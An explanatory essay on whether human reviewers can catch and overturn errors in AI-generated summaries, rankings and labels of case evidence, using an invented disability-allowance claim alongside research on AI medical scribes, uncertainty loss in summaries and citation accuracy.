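# Can a human reviewer check and reject an AI's conclusion after the AI has summarised the evidence?

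## What the reviewer sees after an AI has processed the evidence

In AI-assisted review, an AI system reads a body of evidence and a person then makes a decision using its output. The output may be a summary, a ranked list, a label or a score, often with a conclusion. Many of these systems use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. Hospitals use them to summarise patients' notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes one that summarises asylum interviews for British officials. Three English councils are testing a prototype that sorts and summarises householders' planning applications and offers an initial assessment. A planning officer must approve every assessment, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*.

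The source record is the evidence before any AI has processed it. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject the AI's conclusion. The affected person is the person the office is making a decision about. Policy documents usually call the reviewer the "human in the loop" and treat them as the safeguard against the AI's mistakes. This safeguard works only if the reviewer can tell when a conclusion is wrong and can then change or reject it.

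### One claim through five stages

In an invented case, a public office pays a mobility allowance to anyone who cannot walk 50 metres on most days. Mrs Lind applies, and her 64-page file contains a form, two letters from her doctor, a physiotherapist's report and an interview transcript. On page 31, she tells the interviewer that on a good day she walks to the shop, 200 metres away, but that most days she does not get past her garden gate. The gate is ten metres from her door. The physiotherapist writes that she walks with a stick. If the office believes this evidence, she qualifies.

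Her claim passes through five stages: source record, AI processing, AI conclusion, human review and, if she objects, a challenge.

When there is only the source record, an officer who takes up the claim has all 64 pages and has not been given anyone else's conclusion. He may tire or misread, and the interviewer's choice of questions has already shaped the file, but he can see every fact in it.

The AI reduces the file to a single page, which includes two key sentences: "Mrs Lind walks 200 metres to a local shop. She uses no walking aid." The AI has dropped the remark about the gate and reversed the evidence about the stick. Before the officer sees anything, the system has already decided which passages bear on mobility and which of two statements about distance to keep. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes the general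 point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the output on a user's screen often reflects a series of intermediate decisions the system has already made.

The AI then concludes: "Refuse. Walking distance exceeds 50 metres." This looks correct given the summary, leaving aside the words "on most days". An officer who checks the recommendation against the summary will find that they agree, because the problem arose earlier, when the AI summarised the evidence.

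At human review, the officer sees the one-page summary and the recommendation, with a button to accept it and perhaps another to change it. Whether he can also see the 64 pages depends on how the office built the system. The summary may include source references, which are links or citations from a statement to the passage it is based on. A reference beside "200 metres" would take him to page 31, where Mrs Lind mentions the gate in the same answer. If she had mentioned the gate ten pages later, he could have confirmed the distance from that reference but would not have learned about the gate.

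The office refuses the claim and Mrs Lind challenges the refusal. She has the decision letter and knows how far she can walk, but she has probably never seen the AI's summary. A second reviewer takes the case, with the file, the letter and her objection. If the office did not keep the summary, this reviewer may well find that the refusal was wrong but will struggle to work out why, and the same fault may affect other people's claims.

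### Summaries, rankings and labels

The office could have used AI on the same file in other ways, and the officer would then have held something different.

Summarising produces new text, which can misstate the file in any sentence or leave something out. Ranking produces an order, often with a cut-off. Suppose the office ranks 400 claims by apparent need and officers have time to read only the top 100 in full. Mrs Lind is ranked 230th, so no officer opens her transcript, even though nothing false has been written about her. Classifying gives an item one of a fixed set of labels, such as "low mobility need", or a score, such as 0.31. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes a classifier that the British department uses on responses to public consultations. Several language models each match a response to a theme, and the match stands only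 if a majority agree.

Real systems mix these operations, as the planning prototype does, but it helps to distinguish them because they allow different kinds of checking. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York court rules on AI, contrasts newly written legal text with the older practice of sorting documents in a lawsuit. The sorted set is closed, so someone can measure recall (the share of relevant documents that the system found) and precision (the share of its selections that are relevant). A newly written document has no closed set to measure against, and Williams concludes that statistical methods do not apply to it.

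That seems too strong for summaries, since researchers can count errors across a large batch of them. But Williams is right about the single case, because the officer could not tell from an average error rate whether the page about Mrs Lind contains errors.

### What can go wrong on the page, and in the reader

A commission is a statement in the AI's output that the source record contradicts or does not support, such as "she uses no walking aid". Language model researchers often call this a hallucination. An omission is a relevant fact in the source record that the output leaves out, such as the garden gate.

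The word "relevant" is important in that definition because a one-page summary of 64 pages should leave out nearly everything. A reviewer has to judge what the decision needs before calling a missing fact an omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written hospital discharge instructions, counts a missing fact as an omission only if it is clinically salient and necessary for safe and effective care. For Mrs Lind, the equivalent test is whether the fact bears on the 50-metre rule.

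Errors of omission are also harder to catch than errors of commission. Williams points out that a reviewer can look up a doubtful statement that appears on the page. Nothing on the page points to an omission, so the reviewer can find one only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians at the University of California, San Diego found both omissions and errors when they tried a tool that summarises patients' charts. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it summarised mentioned this. In another case, a physician noticed that the cardiology note graded a patient's narrowed heart valve as severe, while the summary called it moderate. Across 147 summaries with written comments,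 the researchers counted 46 remarks about missing information and 5 about hallucinated or erroneous information. These counts include only what ten physicians happened to notice and write down, so they don't measure how many omissions there were. The tool also ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could take in only a few notes at a time. The proportions may look quite different with current models, but omissions are hard to notice whichever model writes the summary.

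Automation bias is a fault in the reader: the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The officer shows it if he accepts the refusal because the system is usually right and leaves the file shut. (Psychologists who study automation also speak of omission and commission errors, but they mean the user's errors: missing a problem because the machine raised no alert, or acting on its wrong advice. Here the two words always refer to the AI's output.)

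The EDPS cites as an example the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool's recommendation. That alone does not establish bias, since an officer who had studied the case and agreed with the tool would have made the same decision. Distinguishing deference from agreement requires knowing what the officer would have decided without the tool.

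### Reconstructing, rejecting and contesting

Reconstructing means reaching a conclusion from the source record without relying on the AI's, and seeing where the two conclusions differ. The officer would do this by reading the transcript, concluding that Mrs Lind qualifies, and noticing that the summary left out the gate. Working through the summary and reaching "refuse" again is not reconstruction, because the summary already contains the error.

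Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets a related test for the written record of a decision. A reader who has only that record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, re-derive it (or see exactly why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record's statements about the decision must also be true. Brandes treats whether the decision was right as a separate question. The office could file a frank and complete account of why it refused Mrs Lind and still have been wrong to refuse her.

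Rejecting the AI's conclusion means stopping it from taking effect, so that the refusal letter is not sent. Contesting a decision means challenging it on stated grounds before someone who can change it, and it is normally the affected person who does this. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting from what the technical literature calls recourse. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and advising the person how to get a better one next time, which is not what Mrs Lind wants. Contesting starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong.

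The same paper names three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse the result. The first is incorrect information about the person, such as the missing stick. The second is evidence that the system neglected and that would overturn the result, such as the gate. The third is disagreement about the person among equally well-supported models. Freiesleben and his co-authors had in mind prediction models with fixed input fields, but the first two kinds also apply fairly easily to a summary.

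Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they base their definition of contestability on the lower threshold. The physiotherapist's remark about the stick would probably get Mrs Lind a review, but it would not get her the allowance, since plenty of people walk 200 metres with a stick. Page 31 could get her both. Huang and Grote set aside decisions in which a person has the final say, as in Mrs Lind's case, as a harder problem, because the affected person then needs to know how the decision-maker used the AI's recommendation as well as whether it was sound.

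Each of these abilities can exist without the others. Suppose the officer reads the transcript and sees that she qualifies, but only a team leader may depart from a recommendation, and the team leader never does. The officer has reconstructed the right answer but cannot reject the wrong one. In 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group similarly had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

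Now suppose that he can override any recommendation with one click but sees only the summary, which gives him no reason to do so. He lacked causal power in the first situation, and here he lacks epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation to act well in it), to use the terms of *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that effective oversight needs both, along with self-control and fitting intentions. It also warns of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), similarly says that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

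Mrs Lind can successfully contest the decision even if the officer had neither the power nor the knowledge to reject the AI's conclusion, because she knows about the gate without opening any file and an appeal panel can act on what she tells it. Her challenge can also fail even if he had both. He may have had the transcript and the override button but been in a hurry, and the letter to her may give no reasons and no address for an appeal. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the practical test is whether someone in her position can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense.

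### Verification and judgement

"Human in the loop" covers two different jobs, which Frederickson separates for medical evidence reviews in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*. Verification is checking whether an output matches a target that someone has already set. Judgement is choosing the target, or choosing which errors to risk to avoid others.

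The officer can check on page 31 whether Mrs Lind told the interviewer that she walks 200 metres. But no passage in the file settles whether sixteen bad days in a month count as "most days", or how much her own account should weigh against a doctor's letter that never mentions walking. Two careful officers could differ on both questions. Frederickson's example is screening borderline studies for a review, where the right balance between missing a useful study and admitting a useless one depends on what the review is for. Adding a human reviewer does not resolve such a case unless someone makes the rule and the trade-off explicit.

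The source is a conference abstract that presents a conceptual analysis without measurements, so it doesn't show how often people confuse the two jobs. The distinction still affects how to interpret a claim that an AI "agrees with human reviewers". Agreement on what the transcript contains suggests that the system extracts facts accurately, but agreement on borderline cases may mean only that the system and the reviewers share the same leanings.

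It also affects the stage at which an organisation has people check the AI's work. Computer Weekly reports that Department for Transport staff review the list of themes before the models sort responses under it. That review is largely a judgement about what the public's answers are about. Someone who only spot-checked the sorting afterwards would be checking it against that list, and would not easily notice a missing theme.

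In Mrs Lind's case, the recommendation to refuse already includes the judgement that her good-day distance is the one that counts. If the office tells the officer to "check the summary", he may verify every sentence without making that judgement himself. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers who rely on human oversight may confuse human presence with human judgement.

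### What has to hold for the error to come out

For someone to catch and correct the mistake about Mrs Lind, several conditions matter:

- The evidence has to survive. Either the gate makes it into the summary or the full file stays within the officer's reach.
- He needs a path from a statement such as "200 metres" back to the passage behind it.
- If the system explains its recommendation, the explanation has to be usable for finding a mistake. One that merely makes the refusal sound reasonable could do harm.
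- He has to be attentive, which depends on his workload and on how often the system has been right before.
- Some check has to be independent of the AI's conclusion, for instance an answer that he writes down before he sees the recommendation, or a colleague who works from the file alone.
- Someone, whether the officer or an appeal body, must have the power to overturn the result.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes several of these. It asks EU institutions whether they can trace decisions to their grounds, cap each operator's workload per shift, write the power to override into the job description and offer affected people an accessible appeal. The EDPS presents it as a self-assessment aid, and an office could tick every box without knowing whether its officers would have found page 31.

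## What is lost when evidence is summarised, ranked or classified

The one-page summary of Mrs Lind's file leaves out the garden gate, so her officer cannot find it by reading the summary more carefully. Summarising, ranking and labelling lose different information, so what he is missing depends on which of these the AI did with the file.

### How each operation loses evidence

A system that summarises selects material and then rewords it. Selection drops facts, as it did with the gate. Rewording can make an uncertain statement firm. If Mrs Lind's doctor wrote that her pain "may be" arthritis and the summary reads "has arthritis", the summary presents a suspicion as a diagnosis. Rewording can also turn a single observation into a general claim. If the physiotherapist noted that she managed 60 metres on the morning of the assessment and the summary reads "can walk 60 metres", it describes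 a general ability, which counts against her under the 50-metre rule. Neither sentence looks odd to someone who has not seen the original.

Ranking leaves every file intact but represents it only by its position. Mrs Lind's place, 230th out of 400, doesn't show how far her score was from the cut-off at 100, or why. The claims at 100 and 101 may have almost identical scores, yet only the first is read in full. Mistakes are also harder to find among claims ranked too low than among those ranked too high. An officer who opens a claim ranked too high will soon see that it is weak, but nobody opens one ranked too low unless the applicant complains or the office samples the files it set aside.

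A label doesn't show how close a claim was to the cutoff. If the system marks every score below 0.5 as "low mobility need", claims scoring 0.49 and 0.02 look the same to the officer, although he would probably want to read the first one himself. The label also doesn't show what the system counted as "mobility" or "low".

The criterion can matter a great deal. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, had language models label papers "include" or "exclude" for six literature reviews in software engineering, and compared the labels with researchers' own decisions. In a review about women in open-source software, they recorded 18 cases in which a model excluded a paper that the researchers had kept, and one case of the reverse. Several of the lost papers dealt with matters such as people disengaging from projects, but their abstracts did not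 use the words "contribution" or "participation". Across all six reviews the balance was more even, with 49 losses and 59 wrong inclusions. (The researchers put five of these disagreements down to their own mistakes.)

One of the six tasks was to pick out, from 445 papers on AI in software testing, those conducted in the software industry. The researcher counted any company that develops software, but one model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count a truck maker as part of that industry. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, accepted almost any claim of relevance to industry. When three models all had to agree before a paper was included, 43 papers got in. If the researchers had used two of those models and let either one admit a paper, 228 would have got in, so 185 papers would be excluded under the first arrangement and included under the second. The researcher's own count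 was 33. Mäntylä and colleagues chose the stricter rule partly because they had seen how badly the looser one did, so the good agreement they report for the stricter rule is somewhat flattering. Their tool asked each model for a short rationale, which may help a reviewer spot an odd criterion that the label alone would not reveal.

### The limit on anything made from the file alone

Information theory sets a limit on what a reviewer can learn from any of these outputs. Let T be the true answer (whether Mrs Lind qualifies), E the source record, and S everything the AI passes on, including its recommendation. The mutual information I(T;E) is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing E reduces uncertainty about T. If the AI makes S from E alone, then

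I(T;S) ≤ I(T;E).

This is the data processing inequality. "From E alone" means that nothing else connected with the true answer may influence S. Random variation is allowed, since a language model can word the same summary differently on two runs.

The proof takes two lines. The information that E and S jointly carry about T can be split in two ways:

I(T;E) + I(T;S|E) = I(T;S) + I(T;E|S).

The term I(T;S|E) is what the summary adds about T for someone who already has the whole file. It is zero because the summary was made from the file alone. The loss is therefore I(T;E) − I(T;S) = I(T;E|S), which, like all mutual information, is never negative. It equals what someone who has read only the summary could still learn about T from the file.

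A summary can leave out much of the evidence without losing anything that matters to the decision. A page about Mrs Lind would lose nothing relevant if it included the gate, the stick and whatever else bears on the 50-metre rule. But if the page omits relevant evidence, no one can recover that evidence from the page alone. This limit also applies to a second AI that edits or checks the summary without access to the file.

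In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a related result about decisions. Someone who has the full file, E, can match any decision rule that uses the summary, S, by producing S from E and then applying the same rule. So the best rule based on the file is at least as good as the best rule based on the summary, whatever weight the office puts on wrong refusals and wrong awards.

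Both results assume an ideal reader who misses nothing and has unlimited time. They put an upper limit on what anyone could get from the summary S, but they don't measure how much a tired person gets from the evidence E. An officer with twenty minutes to read 64 pages may well decide better from a good summary, which is a reasonable argument for providing one.

### Eighty files with the same summary

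Suppose another office handles claims that depend on whether the applicant's account is consistent. The AI gives 80 files the same summary, "account inconsistent, refuse". The refusal is right in 60 of them. In the other 20, the AI left out a passage in the transcript that explains the inconsistency, for example that the interpreter had confused two calendars.

A reviewer who sees only the summary cannot tell the 20 valid claims from the 60 invalid ones, however careful or sceptical he is. If he accepts every recommendation, he wrongly refuses 20 people, and if he rejects every one, he wrongly grants 60 claims. Granting some claims on a hunch doesn't help, because each grant is three times as likely to be wrong as right. In the terms of the inequality, a one-in-four chance of a wrong refusal is about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per file. The transcript would remove all of that uncertainty, but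 the shared summary removes none of it.

If the reviewer now opens a random quarter of the files, he reads 20 transcripts and finds, on average, 5 of the 20 wrong refusals, provided he recognises the explanation when he sees it. Because the sample is small, the number he finds will vary by chance, usually between 2 and 8. About 15 wrong refusals remain undiscovered, but he learns that this summary is wrong about one time in four, which is a good reason to open the remaining 60 files.

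### What escapes the limit

The reviewer may know things that are in neither the file nor the summary. If he has interviewed applicants from the same region, he may suspect a calendar mix-up as soon as he reads "inconsistent". The inequality limits what he can learn from S but not his use of this prior knowledge.

Contradictions inside S can also reveal an error. If one line of Mrs Lind's summary reads "uses no walking aid" and a later line mentions a replacement tip for her stick, the officer can tell without opening the file that something is wrong. This is consistent with the inequality, because the contradiction is part of S. The officer learns that he needs the file, but he usually can't tell which line is true. The 80 summaries above contained no such contradictions, so they could not be checked without the files.

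The AI may also draw on knowledge from outside E. A language model might add from its training that two medicines on Mrs Lind's list can cause dizziness when taken together, a fact that isn't in her file. S then no longer comes from E alone, and it may contain more information about the true answer than the file does. But a model can also fill a gap with something plausible and false in the same way, and the reviewer sees the same kind of sentence in both cases.

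### What AI scribes leave out and get wrong

We can't tell from the inequality how large the losses are in practice. The most detailed recent count comes from medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which draft a note from a medical consultation for the clinician to sign. They ran 142 consultations through the products and got 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recorded or simulated British and American encounters, and the team wrote 40 themselves, so no real patient was involved.

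A language model checked every note against the transcript twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of notes (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The products had no patient records, and the rate falls to 24.8% if we exclude the invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have prevented.

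The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the patient's answer was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had said aloud and kept only the advice that followed from it. Notes from all three products recorded plans as completed events, such as an ECG (a heart tracing) that the patient still had to book. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called them "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug.

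Two of the products also wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. The clinician who signs such a note is in an unusually good position to catch this, since he knows that he was on the phone. A colleague who reads the note a month later has only the note, and is in the same position as the reviewer with 80 identical summaries. (Fox and colleagues did not test how many of the errors a signing clinician would catch.)

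The 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. On a sample of 1,295 proposed errors, the same model upheld 9.3% when told to refute whatever it defensibly could, and 79.0% when asked what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Under the lenient instruction, 96.5% of the sampled notes contained at least one error. Clinicians checked a small number of the surviving findings: a physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But both also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be genuine. Either the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them, and the study's results are consistent with both explanations.

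Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the error rate being high and disputed, because they build AI evaluation tools at a company called Composo. They did not use their own product in the study, and they published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the count.

### How much of the error is omission

Omissions made up 23.1% of the census's findings, which is surprisingly low compared with the 54% to 86.3% that Fox and colleagues report for three earlier audits with human reviewers. Biro and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors read scripted consultations to two products, and omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five products and found an omission share of 76.3%. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4, which is not a dedicated scribe, and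 found a share of 86.3%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the method. A checker can settle whether a dose is right by looking at the text, but has to judge whether a missing fact is relevant. The census panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Of 40 rejected omissions that the team examined, the panel had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a reader might not look there.

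The share of errors that are omissions also doesn't show how often omissions occur. If a product makes two errors and both are omissions, its share is 100%. The results are much closer together when measured as the percentage of notes containing an omission, which was 15.4% in the census and 18% in a pilot where physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes.

Some apparent omissions are trivial, and some happen before the AI starts summarising. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) evaluated their own company's product with hospital staff, who mostly gave its summaries 4 or 5 out of 5. An AI judge had marked some summaries down for completeness, mainly because they did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. Staff had also reported dosing errors, but these involved medication data that the AI had never received,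 so even a perfect summary of the evidence it was given would have omitted those data.

### Uncertain statements made firm

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether summaries preserve a clinician's uncertainty. They marked 9,184 findings in 1,200 hospital documents, along with the words that showed how sure the writer was, such as "possible pneumonia". They then asked three models for a summary that one clinician could hand to another. The models mentioned only 50% to 55% of the findings. Of these, they kept the original level of certainty for 43% to 46% and stated 38% to 42% as definite. When explicitly told to preserve uncertainty, the models did better but still stated 24% to 29% of the findings they mentioned as definite.

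Those numbers probably overstate how much doubt was lost. A short summary ought to drop some findings. A rule-based program marked the phrases, and reviewers found it right 82% of the time. More than a third of the marked phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of", so the figures include lost negations as well as lost hedges.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested a wider set of models, including several from 2026. The changes were mostly in the same direction, but their frequency varied widely with the task. When models rewrote single sentences from radiology reports, the expressed certainty changed in 12.5% to 38.3% of cases. It changed in 2% to 5% of sentences when they worked on whole radiology reports, and in 15% to 25% of claims for academic abstracts, where increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The team checked their method against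 human judgements for single sentences but not for whole documents. Larger models did better on only some tasks.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain when it paraphrased them once, and 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. This is a concern for any office where summaries are based on earlier summaries, for instance as a case passes from a caseworker to a team leader and then into an appeal file.

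Summaries may be especially likely to lose expressions of doubt when the evidence is spoken. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with summaries of them. Conversational hedges were rarer in the summaries, and formal hedges were somewhat more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. An interview transcript like Mrs Lind's is full of conversational hedges such as "I think" and "maybe about", which are the words a summary is most likely to drop.

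### Narrow findings made broad

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, 4,900 in all. They looked for summaries that broadened a conclusion by turning a result about a particular group into a claim about a whole category, moving a past-tense result into the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation. One article concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were already on certain treatments or none. One model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

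Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries of medical abstracts by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B than in the originals, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. An instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

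Peters and Chin-Yee applied a strict test, counting a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader claim, although many readers would accept that change. They agree that such wording is sometimes justified, but they compared it only with the original text and did not ask whether the evidence supported the broader claim. They ran their last tests in March 2025, so the rates for particular models are out of date, but the general tendency may persist in newer models. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than either laypeople or scientists did, which could help explain why the models write so many.

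### Human summaries as a baseline

None of this shows that a person would have done better, and people's summaries also lose a lot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the scribe census, compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Researchers normally treat such reference notes as the correct answer when they score an AI's version. All 98 had material discrepancies, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. In the British set, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. One clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded it as a definite diagnosis.

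That 100% and the scribes' 31.3% were counted by different standards, so comparing them doesn't show that the machines are more accurate. The census shows how much the choice of standard can change the result.

Most direct comparisons favour people over AI. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a physicians' journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, although the experts were writing for other experts, and a press office might have done worse. Fox and colleagues also report a 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues in which thirty blinded raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers. The AI notes scored lower on every measure. An AI scribe company's own study found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

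## Tracing a statement back to its source

Whoever wrote the summary, a reviewer who has the source record can test the summary against it. To reconstruct the conclusion, he would:

1. split the output into single claims;
2. find the passage that each claim rests on;
3. judge whether that passage supports the claim;
4. search the record for relevant passages that no claim mentions.

### The procedure on Mrs Lind's file

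Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because it can be partly right. "Mrs Lind walks 200 metres to a local shop" gives a distance, and its present tense implies that she does this regularly. According to page 31, the distance is right, but she makes the trip only on good days. An officer who checks the sentence as a whole will probably see "shop" and "200 metres" on the page and accept it.

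*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for reviewing scientific papers that follows much the same procedure. The tool splits any statement whose parts need different evidence, then stores each claim with its page number, the passage it comes from, the evidence for or against it, and a status. One of the four statuses is "unverified". An office would need that status too, because the officer can't mark "she uses no walking aid" as right or wrong until he has found something in the file about a walking aid.

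A reviewer judging support also needs to know what the decision depends on. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Page 31 exists and supports "200 metres", but it describes what she can do on a good day, which is not adequate evidence for a rule about most days.

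Source references make most of this checking quicker. They show which statements the system treats as needing support and take the officer straight to a passage he can judge. The Home Office's asylum summaries had no references, so officers have to find the passages themselves. References don't help with the fourth step, finding omissions, because there is no statement to attach a reference to.

Links can also run from the source to the summary. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) built a display that puts a medical note beside its AI summary. When the reader holds down a key, it highlights every passage of the note that the summary covers, so the unhighlighted text is what the summary left out. Their notes were about 300 words long. In a 64-page file, nearly everything would be unhighlighted, and the officer would still have to read it. A keyword search wouldn't be a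 safe substitute, because a search for "walk" or "metres" would miss a remark about never getting past the garden gate.

### What a second reviewer needs

When Mrs Lind challenges the refusal, the second reviewer can repeat the first officer's work only if the office kept:

- the source record as it stood on the day;
- the prompt or criteria the system worked from;
- the model's exact version and settings;
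- the passages the system retrieved, if it searched the file instead of reading all of it;
- the raw output, before anyone edited it;
- every human edit, and who made it.

The reviewer can compare the retrieved passages, the raw output and the final page to find out where the mention of the gate was lost, which determines the repair needed. If page 31 is not among the retrieved passages, the search failed. If page 31 was retrieved but the raw output doesn't mention the gate, the model left it out. If the raw output mentions the gate but the final page doesn't, a person removed it.

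*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-assessment tool that keeps most of this, including document versions, criteria, configurations and a log of what human reviewers did. The study demonstrates the tool on one academic paper and does not test whether the logs help anyone find a mistake. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on AI research tools, argues that such logs usually record the searches a system ran and the documents it retrieved, but not which passage supports which claim. A later reviewer has to guess at the connection unless the system stored it at the time.

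*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* notes that an identical prompt does not guarantee an identical output, so a reviewer who runs the model again on the same file may get a different result. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put the same 30 questions to nine AI systems five times each, in a fresh chat every time. Claude gave exactly ten references on every run, while DeepSeek's number varied.

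Developers also replace their models, so the version that summarised Mrs Lind's file may no longer be available when she appeals. A new run might well include the gate, and the office could then wrongly conclude that the officer had seen it. An office with a legal duty to explain the refusal would have the same problem. But if the office ran the file twenty times and twelve of the summaries left out the gate, it would learn that other claimants are probably at risk.

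### How a reference can fail

The crudest failure is a reference to something that does not exist. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, a 2024 preprint, reported that models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. Web search has reduced the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses cited by ten AI systems, most of them now superseded. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% did not open. Between 3.0% and 13.3% had also left no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, which the researchers take as a sign that the page never existed. (The archive is incomplete, so a few of these may have been real.)

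Some of the other dead links had once worked. For OpenAI's deep research tool, 65% of the dead links led to pages that had since gone offline. An office that relies on web pages should therefore save a copy of each one, because the link may no longer work by the time of an appeal.

Software can catch most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program for testing links, the share that failed to open fell below 1%. The program could not classify another 10% to 20%, partly because some sites have paywalls or block automated visits.

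A working reference may still lead to a paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations from AI agents that had searched biomedical databases to answer unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% led to no source. Of the rest, an AI judge found that 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, and a judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%. One agent stated that a COVID-19 vaccine had stayed about 91% effective, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The agent had the efficacy roughly right and named the correct trial in its text. So a bad reference is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

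Rasheed and colleagues suggest this happens because search tools usually retrieve passages whose content resembles the claim. A search for a claim that a treatment relieves a symptom will return papers that mention both, including any that found no benefit.

Partial support is probably harder for a hurried reader to notice. Jeong's judge rated 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting their claims and 46.7% as only partly supporting them. Suppose Mrs Lind's summary read "She walks 200 metres to a shop without a stick" and cited page 31. The officer would find the shop and the distance on that page but might not notice that it doesn't mention a stick.

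Finally, a system may attach references after it has written the answer. Kambhamettu and colleagues had GPT-4 write each summary, split it into claims, and then match the claims to passages in the note. Medical specialists judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. The researchers acknowledge that links made this way may not reflect how the model wrote the summary.

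When the link was made hardly matters for checking a fact, because the officer can read the passage and judge it either way. The timing does matter a good deal if he wants to know why the system recommended refusal. A system that looks for support after finishing its answer may also pick the one passage that agrees with it and pass over three that don't.

### How often the cited sources support the answer

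Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of generative search engines, which answer queries in prose with links. Most later audits use a language model as the judge so they can cover far more statements. The best known is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) published as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

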